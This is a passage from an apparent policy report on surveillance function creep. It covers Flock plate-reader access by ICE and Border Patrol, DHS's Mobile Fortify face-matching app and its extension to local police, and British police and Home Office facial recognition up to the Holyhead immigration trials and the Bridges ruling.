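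Border Patrol also runs its own plate reader programme, which it uses to identify and detain drivers whose journeys look suspicious, the Associated Press reported in November 2025. Some of these drivers are far from any border. *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to CBP that the agency seemed to have extended the practice into major metropolitan areas, and suggested that it might be unconstitutional. Disconnecting a city's own cameras doesn't affect Border Patrol's readers.

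### The Immigration Violator hotlist

Local cameras can also serve ICE without anyone running a search, through the Immigration Violator hotlist, which only ICE can add to. In *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, Maass (2026) explains how the hotlist works, based on Flock's answers to his questions and the operating manual for NCIC, the FBI database that contains the list.

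When ICE creates a record for a person, it can add a vehicle's plate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be driving that vehicle. The FBI then distributes the list to local agencies. If an agency has selected the topic in Flock's menu, it gets an alert whenever one of its cameras reads a listed plate. ICE does not get the alert, and Flock says the FBI doesn't see it either. Local officers decide whether to ignore the alert, telephone ICE or stop the car. Some state and local officers have a formal role in carrying out immigration enforcement with ICE under 287(g) agreements.

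Some people on the list are foreigners deported for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes, and even many critics of ICE would presumably want the police to notice if one of them returned. Others are foreign-born people who have violated "some section" of immigration law. The list also includes plates connected with administrative warrants, which ICE officers issue without asking a judge. An officer who receives an alert for a stolen car can assume that somebody reported a crime, but an immigration alert may rest only on ICE's belief about a person's status and which car that person drives. The car might well belong to a relative who is a citizen.

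Nobody knows how many departments have selected the topic. EFF sent out dozens of public records requests, and by June 2026 it had useful documents from 13 agencies, some of which had the topic turned on and some of which had it off. Police in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to provide theirs. Many departments publicly state that they use NCIC hotlists without saying which ones, so a resident who reads that the cameras check plates against an FBI list may reasonably assume this means stolen cars.

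In Sparks, Nevada, the police department's Flock camera settings contradict its published rules. A November 2025 copy of the department's public web page about the cameras lists "Immigration enforcement" first among the prohibited uses. The same page lists NCIC among the department's hotlists, and EFF obtained records showing that the Immigration Violator topic was turned on.

The policy could be read as allowing the department to receive these alerts, since enforcement arguably begins only when an officer acts on one, but then the department would have no reason to want them. A more charitable explanation is that somebody selected every topic on the menu without thinking about this one. Readers can't check this from the page, which gives only a combined total for all hotlists of 4,148 alerts in 30 days, or about 138 a day, from 45 cameras. Officers must verify each alert before acting on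 it, which helps catch misread plates but doesn't establish whether the car should be on the list. This is an unusually clear case of function creep because the department had ruled out this use in writing.

### The search for a woman in Texas

Officers can use the network to find a car for any purpose, including to investigate something that is a crime in one state and a legal right in another. On 9 May 2025 someone at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman and typed the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found the entry in the audit of the police department in Prosser, Washington. Texas bans almost all abortions, but, as Garcia and Krishnamoorthi pointed out, the search of more than 83,000 cameras included some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

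The authorities in Johnson County said they had been looking for a missing person. If so, few people object to this kind of plate reader search, and a woman who has taken abortion pills at home may need urgent medical help. The wording of the entry doesn't rule out their explanation.

Later records make this account harder to accept. According to Noticiero Móvil, documents that EFF obtained described the case from the start as an investigation into the death of a "non-viable fetus". The case began when a man told officers he believed a local woman had had an abortion. Further reporting in October 2025 revealed that law enforcement had considered charging her with a crime. The officers may have worried about her safety, but the documents show that they were also investigating her.

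Prosser's cameras became part of a Texas abortion investigation because the town's records were open to a nationwide search. No one in Prosser took part in the search, and the town's police would have had no reason to look for the woman themselves. The search came to light only because the officer was frank about its purpose when filling in a form, and the researchers would have passed over the entry if it had read "missing person".

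### Whose decision is it?

Flock's main defence is that its customers control their own data. Its chief executive said in June 2025 that whom they share it with and how they use it "is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision". He urged customers to read their audits. SlashGear reported that the company also says it shares nothing by default with ICE or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and CBP. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that a Flock spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, told the Atlantic in November 2026 that Flock was the only major plate reader company without a DHS contract.

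This is partly true. Olympia and Mount Vernon kept their records within the state, and the audits suggest that this worked. Auburn's police had apparently enabled the sharing themselves, although the nearby city of Redmond turned off its own cameras after learning that Border Patrol had "improperly accessed" Auburn's system, as a news report quoted by Techdirt put it. The hotlist also has no effect until a local administrator selects it.

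But many of the people making these decisions didn't know what they were choosing, so the decisions weren't really local. Some records officers in Washington seemed not to know how to open the audits that Flock's chief executive had recommended, and Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had never run one. Departments that did check their sharing lists could still have missed Border Patrol, and for months Flock gave inaccurate answers about federal access. SlashGear reports that, according to the ACLU, Flock retains the right to share data even when a police department has opted out.

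Terlecki's point about contracts can also be used against the company. If Flock had a contract with DHS, the public could at least ask to see it, and it would have terms on who may search and for what. At present, ICE gets results through local officers, and no agreement between ICE and Flock governs those searches. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told the Atlantic that this made local police into proxies for ICE and that the system had "no actual speed bumps".

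Advocates of wider use told Axios that the cameras help police track down criminals quickly and make cities safer. Flock regards much of the criticism as hostility to policing itself, and has said that it and its police partners are "under coordinated attack", according to The Blaze. Redmond's police chief, Darrell Lowe, said that no improper access had occurred in his city.

People who favour stricter immigration enforcement see nothing wrong with the new use. Giaritelli (2026) reported in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE, which can include sharing Flock data. Much of this cooperation is legal, and local voters want some of it. Supporters could fairly ask why an officer who may lawfully help ICE should have to ignore a database that the department already pays for. They also argue that drivers on a public road have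 no reasonable expectation of privacy, so searching plate records does not infringe their privacy.

The argument is strong when a department that has openly decided to help ICE searches its own cameras. It is much weaker on a shared network, where the same officer also searches cameras in cities and states that have decided not to help. Voters in one county can't approve the use of cameras in Yakima or Danville. The argument about public roads doesn't solve this problem. Even if it is right about privacy, it would justify any search by anyone, and the towns had told their residents that the cameras were for narrower purposes.

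### Congress's questions in 2026

The first inquiry in Congress began in August 2025, when Robert Garcia and Raja Krishnamoorthi opened what they called a formal investigation of Flock. *Ranking Members Krishnamoorthi and Garcia Demand Accountability from Flock Group Inc* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2025) named abortion surveillance and immigration tracking as the investigation's subjects. Both men were the senior Democrats on their committees, and Republicans controlled the House.

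By October 2026 Democrats were addressing the federal agencies directly. On 23 October, Brittany Pettersen of Colorado announced a letter that she and Krishnamoorthi had organised to demand answers about ICE's "backdoor access" to plate readers, according to Targeted News Service. About three dozen politicians signed the letter, which was addressed to ICE's acting director, David Venturella. They objected that ICE was obtaining the data without a judge's approval or the safeguards of a contract. Their central charge, quoted by Wilkins, was that the searches amount to "the quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system" beyond public oversight. Pettersen's announcement referred to more than 4,000 searches, which matches the figure in the Danville log and may well come from it. If so, the best public count of searches for ICE was then almost a year and a half old. Wilkins reported in late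 November that ICE was increasing its use of the cameras, but gave no newer number.

The FBI wants direct access to plate readers nationwide. In another letter, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told the bureau that the plan "raises the risk of substantial abuses of Americans' data" (Wu, *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers*, 2 October 2026). At present the FBI sends its hotlists to local police and, according to Flock, does not learn where their cameras spot the listed cars. Direct access could let the bureau look up those sightings itself, without a local officer deciding whether to report them.

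## How did face matching built for US borders reach street stops?

CBP announced in September 2018 that it was using facial recognition at ports of entry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Its Traveler Verification Service compares travellers entering or leaving the country with photographs the government already holds, such as passport and visa photos. Airports suit this task because travellers stand still in front of a camera and carry passports, and the government usually knows who is on each flight. The software mostly has to confirm an expected face. But CBP's traveller systems can do one-to-many searches as well as one-to-one comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. This means they can also be used to try to identify people who haven't said who they are.

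In May 2025 immigration agents began using the service on people they met inside the country, through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app became public that June, when 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reported on leaked emails. In one email, ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on anyone whose identity they did not know, which could include people nowhere near a border.

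### What happens when an agent scans a face

An agent can use the app to capture a face, fingerprints or an identity document, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems. The agent usually starts with the face, and the phone sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search IDENT, the US government's largest biometric database. Software can also read the text on an identity document for further checks.

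If the app finds a match, the agent sees the person's name, date of birth, nationality and "alien number", which identifies them in immigration files. The agent also sees whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. These details come from the app's user manuals, which a reporter saw for 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

The match can also lead to many other records. Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance* lists visa and passport databases, the FBI's NCIC, CBP's border-screening and seizure records, and a network that police across the country use to exchange information. An agent can reportedly start a search called a "Super Query" from a face, a fingerprint, a name, a phone number or a vehicle registration. The advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026)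 says in *Mobile Fortify* that the app can retrieve data from several of these databases, but that it is unclear whether it can match faces against their photographs.

DHS's privacy analysis of the app describes one limit on how agents may use the results. ICE undertakes not to act against people who don't match a list of faces called the "Fortify the Border Hotlist", "unless operational circumstances indicate other violations of law" (quoted in Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app*). It is hard to know how much protection this offers. Just Futures Law points out that DHS has not explained who is on the list or how people get onto it, and the exception is broad enough to cover much of what an immigration agent might want to do.

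404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that ICE does not let people decline a scan and that DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The same retention period applies to fingerprints and to photographs that match nobody. DHS also stores the location of each scan, according to Just Futures Law, so even a scan that fails to identify someone leaves a lasting record of where an agent met that person.

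The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology to CBP, which owns and operates the models. ICE has no contract with NEC and did not train, test or evaluate the software. Its agents see only the results. ICE therefore decides whom to detain but depends on another agency to know how often the matches are wrong.

### 200 million images or 1.2 billion?

Published figures for the size of the gallery differ sixfold. The 2025 user manuals cited 200 million images, while Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion. The gallery might have grown, but probably not by that much. A September 2025 DHS document about a version of the app for local police cites more than 250 million records and describes them as "subsets" of the Traveler Verification Service's holdings.

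Most likely, 1.2 billion is the number of face images in all the databases, including several pictures of many people, and the software compares a street photograph with only 200 to 250 million of them. This is an inference from the wording of the documents, but DHS's plans are consistent with it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reported in February 2026 that the department wanted a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and iris scans from all its enforcement agencies. It would have little need for one if agents could already search everything from their phones. To build the system, DHS would probably have to convert old records to a common format, process them again with a new algorithm, or write software to translate between systems.

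If DHS completes the merger, the app could look the same but compare each scan with far more faces, which would raise the risk of false matches.

ICE also buys face searches from Clearview AI, a private company, under a contract signed in September 2025, according to the same chronology. Clearview uses pictures copied from websites, whereas Mobile Fortify uses photographs that people gave the government, often with little choice, to travel or get a visa.

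### Why a match does not verify identity

DHS presents Mobile Fortify as a way to confirm people's identities. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reported in February 2026 that the app can't reliably do this. The app runs a one-to-many search, so an agent who has no name to check gets only similar faces from the gallery, which may belong to other people.

DHS's inventory describes the results more cautiously, as "possible matches". Stanley of the ACLU notes that police departments across the United States similarly say they use face searches to generate leads, which officers should then check by other means. He also expects photos taken with handheld phones on the street to have more of the defects that cause mistakes than photos taken with CBP's equipment at the border. Good results in an airport are therefore weak evidence of how well the same software works at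 a roadside stop.

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned the face of a woman they had detained, and the app returned two different names. Both were wrong, according to testimony from a CBP official in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. One case doesn't show how often the app makes mistakes. WIRED found that ICE had used it about 100,000 times by early 2026, and even very accurate software would get some of those scans wrong. In Oregon, the agents had reason to doubt the results only because the two names differed, and they might have believed the first name if they had stopped there.

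ICE has nevertheless told lawmakers that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. The agency has a reasonable point about birth certificates, which carry no photograph, so an agent can't tell from the paper alone whether it belongs to the person holding it. That is a reason to look for further evidence, but it doesn't make a possible match definitive.

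Even a correct match can give an agent the wrong status, for example if the record dates from before the person became a citizen. A failed search is also poor evidence of a person's status. The gallery seems to consist largely of travel and visa photographs, so it should work best for people who have dealt openly with the border authorities. It may contain no picture of a citizen who has never had a passport, or of someone who crossed the border unnoticed.

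### Scans of citizens and protesters

Agents don't usually know whether a stranger is a citizen, so they scan citizens too. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, partly over the app. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes two encounters from their complaint. In one, an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" before someone pointed a phone at the face of a teenager who had no identification. In the other, agents ordered a man to take off his hat for a photograph although he told them he was an American citizen. These are allegations, but they match DHS's written statement that agents may use the app "regardless of citizenship or immigration status".

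*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used Mobile Fortify throughout Operation Metro Surge, a large federal immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. It argues that the technology harms Black migrants because agents are more likely to scan them and the software is more likely to misidentify them. The difference in misidentification rates depends on the algorithm and the threshold, and the general research cited in the paper doesn't measure it for this app. The difference in scanning would remain even if the software were perfect, because agents choose whom to stop.

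Agents have also scanned people protesting against them. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Congress in June 2026 that the department had used facial recognition on protesters and found that some people at protests in Oregon were also at protests outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in Newark, New Jersey, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Re-identifying people at protests on opposite sides of the country has very little to do with checking passports. Volunteers who observed ICE in Minnesota and Maine also reported that agents photographed their faces and number plates, and often knew their names and addresses.

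The administration denies having a database of protesters, although agents have told observers that their pictures would go into a database of "domestic terrorists". Cooper Quintin of EFF told NPR that officials were "playing semantics". The denial may be literally true, but DHS keeps each photograph from the app for 15 years, along with the location. It could presumably find the people agents scanned at a particular protest without labeling them protesters or keeping a separate list.

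Information from these encounters may also affect later travel. Some people reportedly lost their membership of PreCheck, a US programme that gives approved passengers faster airport screening, shortly after ICE scanned their faces. The timing doesn't prove that the scans were the reason, but court records from a lawsuit by observers in Maine show how ICE's data about a person can reach CBP's screening systems (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Data linkage could therefore work in both directions, with agents using travel photographs to identify people on the street and records of street encounters affecting later airport screening.

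### An app for local police

CBP soon offered face scanning to local officers. On 30 October 2025 an app called Mobile Identify appeared in Google's app store, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*. CBP intended it for officers who carry out immigration enforcement under 287(g) agreements. After a scan, these officers would not see the biographical details that Mobile Fortify displays, only an instruction to contact ICE or let the person go. 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* pointed out that privacy experts had warned that the federal technology would spread to local police.

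By February 2026 the app was no longer available in Google's store, and Just Futures Law could not establish which police departments, if any, were using it. But in June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify Immigration Status* (Cox, 2026) described the "ICE Task Force Module", another app that CBP had developed for local officers.

Mobile Fortify and the module for local police are similar enough that they may be the same product under different names. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* suggests that the module is a form of Mobile Fortify, while NPR considers it unclear whether they share the same technology. The module's privacy analysis lists its launch date as 24 September 2025, so local police may have been able to use it for months before the public learned of it. But the same document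 describes the project as still in development the next day, when ICE's privacy office approved it.

An officer using the module photographs a person, and the phone sends the picture and its location to DHS. The officer receives either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. DHS keeps the photograph for 15 years whether or not it finds a match. The officer gives no privacy notice, so the person may never learn where the picture went.

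Withholding the details from local police protects people's privacy, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch. An ICE agent who sees that a record belongs to a 60-year-old man can tell that it doesn't describe the 25-year-old in front of him. A sheriff's deputy with only a reference code can't make that check without contacting ICE, and the person stopped may have to wait.

Many state and local officers may be able to use the app. By early 2026 ICE had more than 1,300 agreements with over 1,100 state and local agencies, although not all of the agreements allow officers to enforce immigration law on patrol. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that it was unclear whether officers needed a reason to stop someone before using the app. If they don't, they could scan passers-by to check whether any are in the country unlawfully. Nate Wessler of the ACLU objected that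 the app would draw local police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make.

### How DHS approved the new use

A federal agency normally has to assess the privacy risks of a system like Mobile Fortify. Its officials first complete a short threshold analysis to decide whether the system needs a full privacy impact assessment. They concluded that Mobile Fortify did, but CBP and ICE privacy officers then decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", according to a coalition letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy group. That documentation covered older databases. ICE's privacy office did much the same with the Task Force Module, marking the threshold analysis "sufficient currently" and approving it for three years.

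WIRED found that DHS approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. The move from airports to street stops fits this report's definition of function creep, although there is a case for calling it an open change of policy, since officials with authority over the system knowingly built and approved the app. But by relying on the old paperwork, they treated street stops as something the department had already assessed. They never had to justify the whole change in public, and travellers whose photographs were in the gallery had no chance to object. Wessler also says that Congress has never authorised DHS to use face recognition in this way.

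The app came into use before many safeguards were in place. In January 2026, eight months after ICE's launch date, DHS's inventory still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review and an appeal process as "in progress". ICE was calling matches definitive before it had set up a way to appeal against them. The Week's *ICE's facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg* reports that CBP told WIRED it had "sufficient monitoring protocols", while ICE was still developing its own.

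The White House budget office had told agencies to stop using high-impact AI systems that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS didn't publish an updated inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which doesn't discuss Mobile Fortify by name, reports that DHS had by then filled in most of the missing sections for high-impact systems. But some entries became less informative. ICE deleted the safeguard information for a licence plate tool it had used since September 2025 and reclassified the tool as a pilot, which can exempt it from the requirements. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, asked what had happened with the undocumented systems between April and July.

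### The disputes so far

Nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify in September 2025 and asked how it had tested the app. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition or sharply limit mobile scans away from ports of entry. In the Illinois case, the government told the court in February 2026 that it would seek dismissal on the grounds that the court lacked jurisdiction and the state had no valid claim (Mustafa, 2026, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). The case was still open that March.

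A ruling in Kentucky may help people who challenge arrests based on face matches. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face search pointed to him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The decision concerns a local criminal case and doesn't bind immigration agents elsewhere, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with ICE's view that a match alone can settle someone's status.

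DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". It also says in its inventory that without the app, agents have to search several separate systems with little information. Faster searches could help the people they stop, too. Just Futures Law mentions reports that the app has shown agents that a person was a US citizen, which could end a stop sooner. This is probably the best argument for giving agents the app, but it doesn't explain why DHS needs to keep that citizen's photograph for 15 years.

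## How far has British facial recognition spread, and what would the planned law change?

British police use three forms of facial recognition, which Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology* lists as retrospective, operator-initiated and live. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a picture from a crime, such as a still from a shop's camera, with stored photographs. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs someone in the street with a phone app and sees possible matches while the person waits. Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist.

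The phone app is the closest British equivalent of ICE's Mobile Fortify, but it searches police custody photographs instead of travel records. South Wales and Gwent police adopted it at the end of 2024, and other forces want it. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that West Yorkshire Police wrote in its documents that it expected to have the app in 2026, but later said it had set no date.

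British practice is much more restrained than ICE's on data retention. DHS keeps every scan for 15 years, while British live systems immediately delete the data of people who don't match anyone. Liberty, a human rights organisation, calls immediate deletion good practice and wants Parliament to make it law.

### From custody photographs to passports

Retrospective searches mostly use the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police take these when they arrest someone, so the database includes people who were never charged. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, for keeping photographs of two people it had arrested but never prosecuted, one of them a 12-year-old boy. The court told the force to change its policy within months. In 2017 the Home Office allowed people without a conviction to ask for deletion, and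 told forces to grant most requests. But forces can wait until someone asks, so if people don't know about the rule, their photographs stay in the database.

Police added face searching to the database in 2014. Photographs taken to record who was in custody could then be used to link people to later crime scenes. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that searches rose from 138,720 in 2023 to 252,798 in 2024. Police also use custody photographs in live watchlists. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* objects that comparing passers-by with these images "effectively inverts" the presumption of innocence.

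Searching passport and immigration photographs is a much bigger step, because most people in those collections have never been arrested. Police officers have to ask the Home Office to run the search, and specially trained caseworkers in its Immigration Fingerprint Bureau handle the request. The department's guidance sets requirements for running a search, and further ones for sharing or using the result.

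The number of searches is small but has grown fast. Police searches of the passport database rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023, and searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. The campaign groups Privacy International and Big Brother Watch obtained these figures under freedom of information law. They put the passport collection at about 58 million images, three times the size of the custody collection.

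There is a good case for some of these searches. A murderer who has never been arrested has no custody photograph but probably has a passport, and few people would want detectives to ignore the one database that could identify the suspect. But people provide passport photographs to travel, and they can't get a passport without one. Parliament has never voted on whether police should also be able to search those photographs for suspects, or for which crimes. The practice fits the definition of function creep fairly well, because it grew out of individual requests and internal guidance.

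Having to make a manual request currently limits how often police do this. The Home Office is building a national facial matching service that could remove that limit. In December 2025 it said it was testing the service, which would hold millions of custody images. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can start using a new, independently tested algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027. The algorithm is presumably the Idemia software that the National Physical Laboratory tested.

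If the service searched only custody images, it would be a more accurate replacement for what police already have. But once a national service can search one large collection quickly, adding another requires little more than permission. In October 2023 Chris Philp, then policing minister, said he hoped officers would be able to search police and passport photographs together at the press of a button.

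A larger gallery would also produce more mistakes. NIST's tests use a strict setting that gives about one false match in four billion comparisons. At that setting, 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery would produce about five false matches with 19 million custody photographs, and about 14 with 58 million passport photographs. Blurred pictures from crime scenes would probably lead to more errors.

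The older database will remain in use for some time. Attempts to modernise the Police National Database were abandoned because they failed to meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which announced a parliamentary investigation of police technology on 25 November.

### What the live figures count

Policing minister Sarah Jones credited facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*. The number comes from the Metropolitan Police's annual report and counts arrests, not convictions, after live deployments in London.

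| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 (203 deployments) | about 3.1 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | not given | not given | 173 |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | about 7,500 | 0 | 1 or 3 |
| Holyhead port, February 2026 (three days) | thousands | 0 (no alerts matched anyone) | 0 |

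An alert counts as false when officers conclude that the person isn't the one on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts amount to one for every 310,000 faces scanned, or about one in 200 of the 2,077 alerts. The first rate is reassuring for somebody walking past, but the second is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish how biased the system is, but they are enough to justify a proper test. Neither rate includes wanted people whom the cameras missed.

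The Home Office credits the Croydon cameras with reducing crime as well as leading to arrests. It says overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Crime may have fallen for other reasons, and the announcement includes no figures for similar areas without cameras.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching civil orders or notification rules. Such checks are easy to defend in a crowd full of children, but they are supervision of people the police already know. The arrest figures that ministers quote for catching wanted criminals don't separate the two uses. Other watchlists have expanded to include children. Liberty's *Facial recognition consultation opportunity for safeguards* (2025) describes an investigation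 that found hundreds of children on them, some as young as 12.

### From deportation orders to visa overstayers

Britain and Ireland share a Common Travel Area, in which travellers face no routine immigration checks. Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* reported that the Home Office believed people were using this route to avoid "formal scrutiny and detection". The department chose Holyhead in north Wales for a trial because it is the main port for ferry passengers from Ireland.

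Police had already tried live facial recognition at Holyhead Port in May 2024, according to Police Oracle's *North Wales Police run Live Facial Recognition pilot at Holyhead Port* (2024). The published purposes then changed several times in two and a half years.

| Date | Operator | People sought |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | North Wales Police | Suspects, people wanted on warrant and missing people |
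| October 2025 | Immigration Enforcement | People returning in breach of a deportation order |
| February 2026 | Immigration Enforcement | The same, and people wanted on warrant for immigration-related crimes |
| October 2026 | Immigration Enforcement | Also people sought for administrative reasons, reportedly including visa overstayers |

Immigration Enforcement is the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to stay. In October 2025 it was planning a "time-limited" trial of live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with POC at ports* (2025). Politicians were under pressure to deport more people. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) noted that the opposition Conservatives had just suggested wider use of the technology in a plan to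 remove 150,000 people a year.

Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that the November trial led to one arrest after a match and no false alerts. In *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, Harkness (2026) cites the official deployment record for three arrests in nine days. Two of those arrests may have been unrelated to a match. Very little can be inferred from the lack of false alerts, because at the Metropolitan Police's rate, about 40 trials of this size would be expected to produce only one.

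In February 2026 officers returned with a watchlist of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders. Over three days they scanned thousands of passengers, spent tens of thousands of pounds and found nobody on the list, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. Perhaps nobody on the list travelled that week, or the system may have missed people. Officers could test for misses by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) reported that the result raised new questions about whether the technology works for this purpose.

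The Home Office went ahead anyway, publishing version 2.3 of its immigration facial recognition policy, which includes administrative enforcement, on 8 October 2026 and a 62-page data protection impact assessment two weeks later. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026) summarises both. Officers must justify each deployment and restrict who goes on the watchlist, and they can't take enforcement action on an automated alert alone. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) also mentions accuracy thresholds and cooperation with the police. The department is considering using the technology at transport hubs and public events, according to *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

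Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the change a "massive expansion" and argued that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches differs in kind from looking for criminals. The legal distinction is somewhat less clear, because knowingly overstaying a visa is a crime under the Immigration Act 1971, although the Home Office usually removes overstayers without prosecuting them. But Hurfurt is right about the practical difference. Someone wanted on a warrant is on the watchlist because of a court's decision, whereas an overstayer may be there only because of an entry in a Home Office file.

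That file may be wrong. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to earlier errors in eVisas, the digital records that many migrants now use to prove their status. If officers build watchlists from the same databases, a reviewer who checks only the face will not catch such an error. Narita wants the Home Office to explain how it finds and corrects errors before it uses the data this way. Computer Weekly asked the department about this and got no answer.

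Enforcement also adds to the stock of pictures. The Home Office's guidance *Identity management* (2026), updated on 9 October, covers how officers take, store and share the face images and fingerprints of people they encounter. *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, the Home Office's operating procedures for the February trial, already allowed Home Office images on watchlists. A picture taken in one encounter could therefore help officers look for the same person later.

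This looks more like function creep than an openly debated expansion, though the point is debatable. The department had authority over the system, and it wrote down the new purpose and published it, which is more than DHS did with Mobile Fortify. But passengers at Holyhead had no say, and the legal basis for the earlier trials was implied powers that the department derived from the 1971 Act in its *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026). Parliament could not have had these cameras in mind when it passed that Act. The department also made the changes by issuing new versions of a policy for a port trial, after critics had warned that equipment at the port might be put to other uses. Harkness reports that by 5 November, a day after press coverage, the legal mandate had disappeared from the government's website and a new page offered little more than a few links.

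### What the courts settled

The leading British judgment concerns Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom South Wales Police probably scanned twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. He challenged the force with Liberty's support, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that it had acted unlawfully. The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

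The judges did not find live facial recognition unlawful in itself. They agreed with the lower court that the effect on Bridges had been proportionate to the benefits. Police could therefore keep using the technology if they wrote better rules. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on who may appear on a watchlist and when forces may use the cameras. A parliamentary committee asked the government about watchlists for shoplifting and unspecified traffic offences. The government later replied that the College's guidance and independent testing of the algorithms had solved the problems in the Bridges case, Computer Weekly reported.

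A case against the Metropolitan Police concerned the same discretion. In February 2024, the force's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who worked to prevent knife crime. Officers held him for about half an hour and asked for his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy, arguing that it still let officers put cameras almost anywhere they liked. The High Court heard the case in January 2026. The stop is an example of how human review can fail, because officers had Thompson in front of them and still gave weight to the match.

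Bridges was about a camera in a public place and a watchlist, so it has little to do with passport searches, but its principle would apply to both expansions. The law does not adequately limit the interference with privacy if officers can choose freely whose faces to search for and where. A department that can add overstayers by revising its own policy has much of the same freedom.

### What the government plans to change

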